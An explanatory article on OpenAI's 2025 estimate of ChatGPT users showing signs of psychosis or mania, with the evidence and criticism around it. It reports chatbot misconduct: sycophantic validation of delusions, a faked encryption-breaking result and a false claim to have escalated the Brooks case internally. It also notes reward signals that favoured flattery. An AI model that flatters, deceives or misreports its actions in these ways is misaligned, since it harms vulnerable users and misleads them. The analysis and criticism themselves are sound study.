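# OpenAI's 2025 estimate of ChatGPT users showing signs of psychosis or mania, and the r/ArtificialSentience community

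## What OpenAI disclosed in October 2025, and what led to it

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, published estimates of how many people show signs of a mental health emergency while using it. It estimated that around 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is roughly 560,000 people. The estimate appeared in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post mainly about how OpenAI had retrained ChatGPT's default model with the help of more than 170 clinicians.

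The same post gave estimates for suicide risk and for emotional attachment to the chatbot:

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | about 560,000 |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | about 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 1.2 million |

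The rows overlap, since one person can show signs of both self-harm and emotional reliance. Adding them up gives a maximum of 0.37% of weekly users, or about 3 million people, but the real total could be as low as 0.15%. In the suicide row, the user figure covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure covers explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI said all of these were initial estimates that might change materially as its methods improved.

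### The psychiatric terms, and the idea of AI psychosis

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality. *Understanding Psychosis*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), lists delusions and hallucinations as typical symptoms, sometimes with incoherent speech. A hallucination is seeing or hearing something that others do not. A delusion is a fixed false belief that a person holds despite the evidence and that their culture or subculture does not share, such as the belief that people on television are sending them special messages. This definition excludes ordinary religious faith because the believer's culture or subculture shares it.

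Mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy, often with little sleep and grandiose ideas. When it includes delusions, psychiatrists call it psychotic mania.

"AI psychosis" is a popular name, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits of use interact with features of the chatbot, but call this mechanism provisional.

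The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard first raised the idea before it had a name, in an August 2023 editorial in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. He warned that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had no cases then, only his own experience with ChatGPT and similar programs and what he calls a gut feeling, as he recounts in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Chatbot users and their relatives then began writing to him. He now says he is quite certain that chatbots can cause delusions, but adds that his opinion is "quite uninteresting" until somebody tests the hypothesis.

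He blames sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how a model can learn to exploit its raters' quirks, producing answers that look better without being better. In *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard (2025) explains how sycophancy could feed a delusion gradually, as a user offers a slightly odd thought, the chatbot confirms it, the user's next thought goes a little further, and so on.

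Østergaard suspects that chatbots contribute to mania more directly, by matching the user's elated mood, keeping pace with racing thoughts, feeding heightened sexual interest and being available all night. He tested this by opening a free ChatGPT account and pretending to be at least mildly manic. The chatbot encouraged him, drafted a flirtatious text to a waitress and named his imaginary company, which was to sell a cryptocurrency tied to the movements of the planets. This was a single conversation, and he admits that he held it to prove a point and may have steered the chatbot's responses.

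### The GPT-4o updates of March and April 2025

OpenAI had some warning from research its safety team conducted with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in autumn 2024. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their conversations also had more emotional content, sometimes including pet names and discussion of whether the AI was conscious. This correlation doesn't show whether heavy use harms people or unhappy people use the chatbot more.

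In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders began receiving puzzling emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The senders said it understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that Altman asked a few of his lieutenants to look into it. At that point, the company's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for psychological distress.

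ChatGPT's default model was then GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated every few months. It released one update in late March, known internally as GG, and another on 24 and 25 April, known as HH. HH became notorious within a weekend. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the April update became sycophantic. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreement because people tend to like it. The company's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked harmless alone, together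 weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version, HH, while others kept the old one. Those who tried HH liked it and came back to it more often. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later said this was "the wrong call".

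Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, the March update called GG. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first notice to users, described that version as having "more balanced behavior", but Altman had just written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. The rollback therefore removed the worst version but left hundreds of millions of people using one that OpenAI itself had doubts about.

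### Allan Brooks

The best-documented case of what could happen next is Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lived outside Toronto and had no history of mental illness. The New York Times obtained his full chat history, and DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints the newspaper's analysis.

On 6 May 2025, about a week after the rollback, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi because his eight-year-old son had shown him a video about it. The conversation drifted to physics. Brooks remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the reporters, thought the tone changed from accurate to flattering at about this point. At midnight, eight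 hours into the conversation, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy".

Brooks kept going for 21 days and some 300 hours. He wrote 90,000 words, and ChatGPT produced more than a million. Brooks and ChatGPT developed a supposed new mathematics, and ChatGPT falsely reported that a simulation had used it to break the encryption that protects global payments. The chatbot had started by writing real programs, but when these made little progress it faked a successful result, and Brooks lacked the training to notice.

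That false result led Brooks to believe that he could break encryption and that the world was in danger. To warn people, he sent messages drafted by ChatGPT to security professionals and the US National Security Agency. Almost nobody answered. ChatGPT told him this was because his findings were so serious, and later because at least one security agency was probably watching him. Brooks was skipping meals, sleeping little and using more cannabis than usual. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him.

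Toner calls chatbots "improv machines". A chatbot predicts the next words from patterns in its training text and from the conversation so far. After a week of supposedly major discoveries, another discovery is a more natural continuation than advice to get some sleep. ChatGPT's memory feature had also carried material from old chats into new ones since February, so starting a new chat may not have helped much.

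Brooks broke out of the delusion by describing the whole theory to Google's chatbot Gemini, which put the chance that it was true near zero. But when the reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's chatbot Claude excerpts from the middle of the ChatGPT conversation, both went along with the fantasy much as ChatGPT had. The test was small, with fewer than 20 messages of context each time. Still, it suggests that ChatGPT went along with Brooks in large part because of the accumulated conversation, and only partly because of the sycophancy of one version of GPT-4o.

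Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, read hundreds of pages of Brooks's chat and saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". The therapist Brooks began to see in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Vasan had only the transcript, while the therapist met Brooks after he had given up the belief. Their disagreement matters for OpenAI's estimate because the company also counted signs in conversations.

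Steven Adler, who had worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, later reviewed the same transcripts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). When Brooks realised the truth and wanted to report it, ChatGPT replied that it had escalated the conversation for review inside OpenAI and marked it as a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot do this. Brooks then wrote to the company's support staff about severe psychological harm and received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him. According to Adler, OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so the company had a way to spot such a conversation, but nobody there stepped in.

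### From GPT-5 to the disclosure

In early August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional ideas. On 26 August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued the company for wrongful death. He had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later discussed suicide with it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot periodically suggested a crisis hotline, but also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him instructions for suicide in its last messages. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources or people he trusted. After the parents sued, it acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Raine and Brooks both had very long conversations with ChatGPT.

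By late November the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Reporters find such cases through lawsuits, tips and online posts, so the count is a minimum and can't be used to estimate the rate. It also doesn't show how many of these people would have fallen ill without a chatbot. OpenAI could sample from all its traffic, and its safety team did so after the release of GPT-5 to produce the 0.07% estimate.

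On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 to recognise distress more reliably. By then the company was also under pressure from users who found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. In mid-October Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. The same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI published its estimates on 27 October.

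r/ArtificialSentience is a forum on the discussion site Reddit where people talk about whether AI systems are conscious. Some of those who post there believe that the chatbots they use already are. Outsiders can easily take the 0.07% as a count of such people, but none of OpenAI's three categories covers the belief that a chatbot is conscious, and a belief that a whole forum shares may not meet the definition of a delusion at all.

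## What the 0.07% figure measures, and how it was criticised

OpenAI's estimate refers to "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania", and most of those words limit what the number can mean.

"Signs" here means things people type. Nobody examined these users, and OpenAI can't see how they sleep, how they behave offline or whether a doctor has already diagnosed them. The word "possible" covers messages that only look like symptoms, which might come from a novelist drafting a paranoid character or a woman asking about her father's delusions.

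"Emergencies" seems to mean something more severe than illness, but it's unclear how much more severe. OpenAI's mental health taxonomy, a written guide to the signs of a sensitive conversation and to good and bad responses, also covers "less severe signals, such as isolated delusions". The company didn't specify whether a user with one false belief and no other symptoms counts towards the 0.07%. Allan Brooks, about whom two clinicians disagreed, could be either included or excluded.

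The 0.07% figure includes users who show signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause. Someone who had schizophrenia for twenty years before opening an account counts the same as someone whose first delusion grew out of a chat.

The estimate comes from a statistical sample of conversations, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Because the sample dates from after GPT-5's release, it doesn't describe the spring of 2025, when Brooks began his conversation. OpenAI's post doesn't give the sample size, which matters for something so rare. A sample of 100,000 users would contain about 70 showing signs of psychosis or mania, and chance could easily make that 55 or 85.

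Wired's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs* (2025) reported that OpenAI had also not disclosed exactly how it identifies distress, though the company can consider a user's whole chat history. For instance, if someone who has never discussed science with ChatGPT suddenly claims a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, that could be a sign of delusional thinking. Brooks fits this example well, and a system that read his messages one at a time might have detected only excitement about mathematics.

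### From 0.07% to 560,000 people

OpenAI published only percentages, and reporters reached 560,000 people by taking 0.07% of 800 million weekly users. Wired and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* both used this number. Anything from 0.065% to 0.075% rounds to 0.07%, so the estimate could be anywhere from 520,000 to 600,000 people, before any error in the measurement itself.

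Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs* used OpenAI's figure of about 18 billion messages a week to calculate that the 0.01% share of messages amounts to 1.8 million. Divided among 560,000 people, that is about three messages each, though the 0.01% is so heavily rounded that the true average could be under two or nearly five. An average of three could mean that half a million people each typed a few worrying sentences, or that a small group had very long delusional conversations and a much larger group sent one suspicious message each. OpenAI didn't publish the distribution of messages per person, which would help to separate cases like Brooks's from passing remarks.

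Multiplying the weekly number by 52 also doesn't give a reliable yearly total. The result, 29 million people, would be correct only if nobody showed signs in more than one week. If the same people showed signs every week, the yearly total would be 560,000. Psychotic and manic episodes often last for weeks or months, so many users must show signs in more than one week, but OpenAI did not say how many.

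Some outlets misreported the estimate. A BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline included people with suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, although OpenAI had estimated suicide risk separately. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) changed the period from a week to a month. Landymore made the worst error in *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering*, which presented the figures as perhaps the clearest insight yet into episodes of AI psychosis "being caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI had not tried to measure whether ChatGPT caused them.

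### False alarms and missed cases

In a footnote to its post, OpenAI describes a tradeoff between precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall, the share of real cases that are flagged. A system that flags people on weaker evidence will miss fewer real cases but raise more false alarms. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to get useful recall, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If such a test wrongly flags one healthy person in a thousand, it will produce about ten false alarms for every sick person.

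The table uses two invented systems to show how the same problem could affect the 0.07% figure. OpenAI's real error rates may be very different. The false-positive rate is the share of people without signs of psychosis or mania whom the system flags.

| Invented example, per million weekly users | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| People who really show signs | 250 (0.025%) | 1,200 (0.12%) |
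| Real cases flagged | 200 | 600 |
| Real cases missed | 50 | 600 |
| People wrongly flagged | about 500 | about 100 |
| Total flagged | about 700 (0.07%) | about 700 (0.07%) |
| Precision | about 29% | about 86% |

Both systems flag 0.07% of users, but among 800 million people, the true number with signs would be 200,000 with System A and 960,000 with System B. Both are very accurate in the everyday sense, since each correctly clears at least 99.95% of the people without signs. When signs are this rare, a tiny increase in the false-positive rate can add more false positives than there are real cases.

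A company that knows its error rates can correct for them by subtracting the false-positive rate from the flagged share, then dividing the result by the recall minus the false-positive rate. For System A, that means subtracting 0.05% from 0.07% and dividing by roughly 0.8, which gives the true rate of 0.025%. But the company needs to know the error rates precisely. If the false-positive rate were 0.07% instead of 0.05%, every flagged user could be a false alarm. Recall is also hard to measure, because someone has to find the cases the system missed, and System A misses only 50 people in a million.

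In its post, OpenAI gives no error rates and doesn't say whether the 0.07% is the raw share of users flagged or a share corrected for errors. The true share could therefore be well below or well above 0.07%.

### Comparison with the general population

The annual rate of new psychosis cases is a poor guide to whether 0.07% is higher than expected. The NIMH guide to psychosis cites estimates that between 15 and 100 people in every 100,000 develop psychosis each year, or 0.015% to 0.1%, a range that includes OpenAI's figure. But those estimates cover only people who become psychotic over a year, while OpenAI's covers anyone who shows signs of psychosis or mania in a single week, including people who have been ill for decades.

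Even a perfectly matched comparison wouldn't show whether ChatGPT makes people ill. In another invented example, 0.5% of users have a psychotic illness and one in seven of them writes something that reveals it in a given week. That would produce the 0.07% figure without the chatbot harming anybody. A rate higher than the general population's could mean that people who are already becoming ill are drawn to a chatbot that is available all night. ChatGPT could also be making thousands of people ill even if the rate were lower, if those who already have psychosis mostly avoid it or don't confide in it.

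Some patients in Karthik Sarma's department at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) have psychotic symptoms and use chatbots heavily, but the clinicians don't know how the two are connected. Sarma, a psychiatrist, calls this a "chicken and egg" problem in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. UCSF and Stanford University are studying chat logs to find out. Dated logs could at least show whether a patient's strange ideas came before or after the heavy use.

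*The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review of how patients use language models, concludes that current evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. OpenAI's estimate can't settle the question either. As Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Echo Chamber of One*, it doesn't even distinguish psychosis in general from delusions associated with AI.

### Evidence from clinics

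Hospital records start from the other end, with patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee. The notes ran from December 2022 to April 2026. The researchers looked for AI-related keywords, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and screened the remaining notes by hand to remove accidental matches. They ended up with 73 patients:

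- 28 had used a chatbot in a way that made their psychosis worse, which the researchers classed as AI psychosis. They were 0.013% of all the patients in the search.
- 28 had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use.
- 17 had a neutral interaction with AI, such as looking for recipes on ChatGPT.

OpenAI cannot detect people like those last 17, such as someone with a psychotic illness who only asks ChatGPT for recipes, because their messages show no sign of the illness.

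Among the 28 AI psychosis cases, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 in the neutral group and 8 of 28 in the group with delusions involving AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. But 25 of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication, and 16 had previously stayed in a psychiatric hospital. The researchers judged that a chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. In 18 it had amplified existing symptoms, and in six it had become the object of the delusion. A researcher interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) also considers it "very rare" for AI to be the catalyst, and says that people generally don't come to hospital blaming AI for their illness.

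Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. This timing is consistent with GPT-4o's sycophancy causing harm, but more than half of the study period came after the release, chatbot use was growing quickly, and clinicians were probably becoming more likely to ask about it. Bergson and colleagues accept that their design cannot establish causation.

They also write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates, which is hard to defend. The closest match is OpenAI's 0.01%, but that is a share of messages and theirs is a share of patients. OpenAI's share of people, 0.07%, is about five times as high. Their count covers psychiatric patients at a single American medical centre over more than three years, while OpenAI's covers ChatGPT users around the world in one week. Above all, the Vanderbilt cases are patients whose notes linked a chatbot to worsening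 psychosis, while OpenAI counted possible signs whether or not ChatGPT had contributed.

A Danish study matches OpenAI's figure even more closely, but by coincidence. Østergaard's group searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings of both. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed the mental health of 38 of them, which is also 0.07%. But delusions were the main problem in only 11 of the 38, and mania in fewer than five. The others included patients with suicidal thoughts or eating disorders, and the records spanned almost three years.

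The Danish researchers warned against treating their results as a rate, because clinicians had not systematically asked patients about chatbots. Østergaard fears that the 38 patients are just "the tip of the iceberg". The study doesn't show how these patients would have fared without a chatbot. The researchers also found 32 patients who used one in ways that might help, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

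Clinicians may see more of these cases than their records show. In January 2026 the New York Times published accounts from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, which Becker's Behavioral Health summarised. A psychologist at Vanderbilt reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI, some of whom had no history of mental illness. Bergson and colleagues found four times as many patients across the whole medical centre in more than three years. Perhaps such patients are concentrated among a few specialists, or perhaps other clinicians don't ask about chatbots or don't write down the answer.

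Other accounts in the survey were more alarming. In the previous year, a forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento had evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges. In two of those cases, AI had intensified the person's delusional thinking before the crime. Another psychiatrist described a healthcare professional, restless and taking medication for ADHD, who became convinced after two nights with a chatbot that her dead brother was communicating with her. The clinicians also mentioned benefits, such as practising skills between sessions. Therapists with a striking case have more reason to answer a newspaper's questions, so the survey is better evidence that these cases exist than of how common they are.

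### Criticism, and OpenAI's replies

Much of the first reaction was about how many people the figure represented. OpenAI had called these conversations "extremely rare". Jason Nagata, who studies young adults' use of technology at UCSF, told the BBC that 0.07% of hundreds of millions of users can be "quite a few people". OpenAI replied that the small percentage represented a meaningful number of people and that it was taking the matter seriously. Robin Feldman, a law professor at the University of California, credited the company for sharing the statistics but doubted that people at risk could heed on-screen warnings.

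In a New York Times essay the day after the disclosure, reprinted in DT Next as *Moral hazard*, Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who reviewed Brooks's transcripts, called the statistics a small step but objected that OpenAI had given no earlier figures for comparison. One week's figure can't show whether anything has improved, so it couldn't support Altman's recent claim that the company had mitigated the serious problems. Adler wanted regular reports, perhaps every quarter, like those that YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other kinds of safety data.

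This is a fair criticism. In the same post, OpenAI compared the updated model's responses with those of the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August, so it evidently had data from more than one date. OpenAI does not address the criticism directly in the post, but it warns that its tools evolve and that future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones. It could avoid this problem by running one version of its detection system on conversations from several dates, if it still had them.

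Even then, a trend would need careful interpretation, because the users change as well as the chatbot. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu cites an earlier OpenAI statement that by May 2025 ChatGPT adoption was growing over four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. If millions of new users arrive and few of them are unwell, the percentage can fall while the number of people in trouble stays the same. Raicu also quotes Adler's more general warning that AI companies tend to publish material that makes them look good. She notes that OpenAI used the subtitle of its post to announce a 65–80% reduction in unsatisfactory responses.

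Some mental health professionals think OpenAI may be understating the risk. Altman had written that serious problems could arise for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". The professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the people most vulnerable to a chatbot's constant validation include those prone to delusional thinking, who may be 5% to 15% of the population. If ChatGPT's users resemble the general population, that is 40 to 120 million of them. The two figures are compatible because the 0.07% covers only users who show signs of an emergency in a given week, a far smaller group than those prone to delusions. The 0.07% therefore can't serve as an estimate of how many users a sycophantic chatbot could harm.

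Au Yeung and colleagues note that OpenAI reported its figures without external validation, and nobody outside the company has checked the 0.07% figure since. OpenAI says that the more than 170 clinicians who took part in the wider project wrote and rated model responses and advised on its approach. It does not say that they checked which users its system had flagged. Independent clinicians could audit the system by reading a mixture of flagged and unflagged conversations, without knowing which was which, and estimating the error rates. They would have to read a great many private conversations to find the missed cases, and they would probably still disagree about people like Brooks.

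Casey Newton of Platformer welcomed the disclosure and hoped that OpenAI would release updated data in six months or a year. More than 13 months later, OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate. Au Yeung and colleagues, in August 2026, and Bergson and colleagues, in October 2026, still relied on the October 2025 estimate.

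## How OpenAI changed ChatGPT, and whether the changes worked

OpenAI changed ChatGPT before it published its estimates. On 3 October 2025, it made an updated version of GPT-5 the default model, after a process it describes in five steps: it defined the harms it was worried about, began to measure them, checked its definitions with outside mental health experts, retrained the model and changed the product, and then measured again.

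OpenAI used its taxonomies, which are written guides to sensitive conversations, both to teach the model which responses were good and to score its responses. A high score therefore shows that the model learned the guides. The model could score well even if the guides are wrong about what helps someone with a delusion.

OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. According to the company's summary, a model should support users' real-world relationships, respond safely and empathetically to possible delusion or mania, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. It should also "avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that potentially relate to mental or emotional distress".

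That last rule matters most for psychosis. It requires the model only to withhold agreement, not to diagnose anyone or argue. But the model has to detect that a belief may be connected with distress, and Allan Brooks was more excited than distressed for much of his three weeks. The instruction about mania could cover someone like him if the model identifies mania that looks like enthusiasm. OpenAI says the revision made longstanding goals more explicit, but its models had not always met those goals. The company had already listed sycophancy as a behaviour to avoid before it released the flattering GPT-4o update in April.

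Retraining the default model doesn't help people who choose another one, and GPT-4o was still available in late August. OpenAI therefore began rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. This works only if its systems recognise a conversation as sensitive. The company also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added gentle reminders to take a break during long sessions. Brooks, who averaged about 14 hours a day, would presumably have seen many of these reminders, but his belief that the world was in danger would have given him a reason to ignore them. OpenAI's post doesn't give separate results for the rerouting or the reminders.

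### The sample reply about aircraft

OpenAI published a sample exchange to show what it wanted from the model. After many earlier messages, a user writes that a vessel hovered above the house, planes are targeting them, and these aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. Psychiatrists regard the feeling that someone else is putting thoughts in one's head as a characteristic symptom of schizophrenia.

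The model thanks the user for sharing this and acknowledges that they are scared. Then it contradicts the delusion directly: "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It offers another explanation, that stress can make normal things feel hostile, without disputing that the user saw something odd in the sky. It suggests slow breathing and naming things the user can see, touch and hear, recommends talking to a professional or a trusted person, and gives the US crisis line number. It ends by asking what feels most frightening.

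GPT-4o, by contrast, called implanted thoughts a "fascinating development" when Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave it a similar prompt in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*.

Some clinicians would still find fault with OpenAI's reply. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) lists seven yes-or-no criteria for responses to people with psychosis, developed with three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists. A response fails one criterion if it challenges the delusion, because the user may look for reasons to defend it. It fails another if it gives practical advice, because nobody has yet shown that a language model can advise such people safely. OpenAI's reply does both, though it would pass the criterion about recommending professional help.

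Nicholls and colleagues, who include psychosis researchers at King's College London, count challenging a delusion as a *safe* behaviour. The same reply would therefore gain points from one group and lose them from the other, so any score for "good" responses depends on which clinicians wrote the standard. Contradicting the user seems easier to defend here, where the user is frightened and begging for help, than when the user is calm and certain.

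### What the clinicians did, and how often they agreed

OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. About 170 of them, all psychiatrists, psychologists or primary care doctors, contributed to this project. Some wrote ideal responses for the model to learn from, and the psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses in all.

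OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Two people labelling responses at random would agree 50% of the time if they each labelled half of them undesirable, and 58% of the time if they each labelled 30% undesirable. OpenAI didn't publish the share its clinicians labelled undesirable, so it's hard to tell how far their agreement exceeded chance.

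Clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so a model that scores 92% against OpenAI's taxonomy has not necessarily satisfied 92% of clinicians. This is less of a problem when comparing two models, because random disagreement among raters usually makes a real difference look smaller. That assumes the raters didn't know which model wrote each response, and OpenAI doesn't say whether they did.

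### OpenAI's three results

OpenAI measured the October model in three ways for each of its three categories:

| Measurement | Compared with | Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant responses in live traffic | GPT-5 of 15 August | 65% fewer | 65% fewer | about 80% fewer |
| Undesired responses, according to clinicians | GPT-4o | 39% fewer (n=677) | 52% fewer (n=630) | 42% fewer (n=507) |
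| Compliance on deliberately hard cases, according to automated graders | GPT-5 of 15 August | up from 27% to 92% | up from 77% to 91% | up from 50% to 97% |

The live-traffic result, the source of the 65–80% in the post's subtitle, is the closest to what users experienced. But OpenAI gave only the relative change, so non-compliant responses to people with possible psychosis might have fallen from 30% to about 10%, or from 3% to about 1%. Without the actual rate, nobody can work out how many of the estimated 560,000 people still got a non-compliant response.

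The clinicians' result is the only one of the three that OpenAI attributes to human judges, and it is the least favorable. On challenging conversations, the October model still gave 61% as many undesired responses as GPT-4o.

The rise from 27% to 92% looks the most impressive because it means that non-compliance fell by almost 90%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the test around cases its existing models were handling badly, so the August model was bound to score low. AI models graded the responses, and the addendum describes the score as the share that didn't break OpenAI's policies, which sounds like a lower bar than fully meeting the desired behaviour.

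The three results can't be combined, because they come from different conversations, judges and baselines. A response that fails to comply fully with the taxonomy also may not be one that a clinician would call undesirable. If the October model had 35% of the August model's failures and 61% of GPT-4o's, the August version of GPT-5 would have had about 74% more failures than GPT-4o, which OpenAI's data don't show.

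### Independent tests

An outside team happened to test ChatGPT on 28 and 29 August 2025, five weeks before the update. Shen and colleagues reported the results in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (*JAMA Psychiatry*, 2026). They wrote 79 messages that someone with psychosis might send and 79 neutral messages of similar length, then gave all of them to three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians rated the 474 responses without knowing which version had produced them.

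The odds of getting a worse-rated response were 43 times as high for psychotic messages as for neutral ones with free ChatGPT, 14 times as high with GPT-4o, and 9 times as high with GPT-5 Auto, the paid default. Odds 43 times as high don't mean 43 times as many bad responses. If 5% of the neutral messages got a flawed response, an odds ratio of 43 would mean 69% of the psychotic ones did, and an odds ratio of 9 would mean about 32%. The margins of error for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Auto overlap widely, so GPT-5 may not have been better than GPT-4o at responding to psychotic messages in August.

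The study can't show whether the October update worked, but it supports OpenAI's finding that the August model had serious problems. According to Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026), the researchers acknowledged that at least two new versions had come out since their test. The Washington Times (2026) reported their concern that the free version, which poorer users depend on, was the weakest.

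In an exploratory analysis, Shen and colleagues also found that grandiose or disorganised messages got inappropriate responses more often than delusional ones. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* describes a role-play in which a user claimed to be invincible and able to walk through traffic, and ChatGPT-5 congratulated him on his "god-mode energy". That conversation may have taken place before the October update, but it illustrates why a chatbot trained to be encouraging has trouble responding to grandiosity.

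Nicholls and colleagues ran the most controlled test of long conversations. In September 2025 a researcher had a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 while playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The chatbot took the name Anima, said it was becoming conscious and helped Lee log evidence for the simulation. In December the researchers gave five models none, 50 or all 116 of these turns as conversation history, presenting the chatbot's replies as the model's own. They then sent test messages about topics such as stopping psychiatric medication or cutting off family.

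Human coders, who did not know which model they were reading, scored each response from 0 to 3 for risky and safe behaviour. GPT-5.2 Instant, which OpenAI released that month, averaged 0.12 for risk and 2.35 for safety. The original 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged 1.51 and 0.37. As the replayed conversation got longer, GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 to 2.12, while GPT-5.2 became slightly safer. The difference is large, but the test used one invented user and, for almost every test message, a single response from each model.

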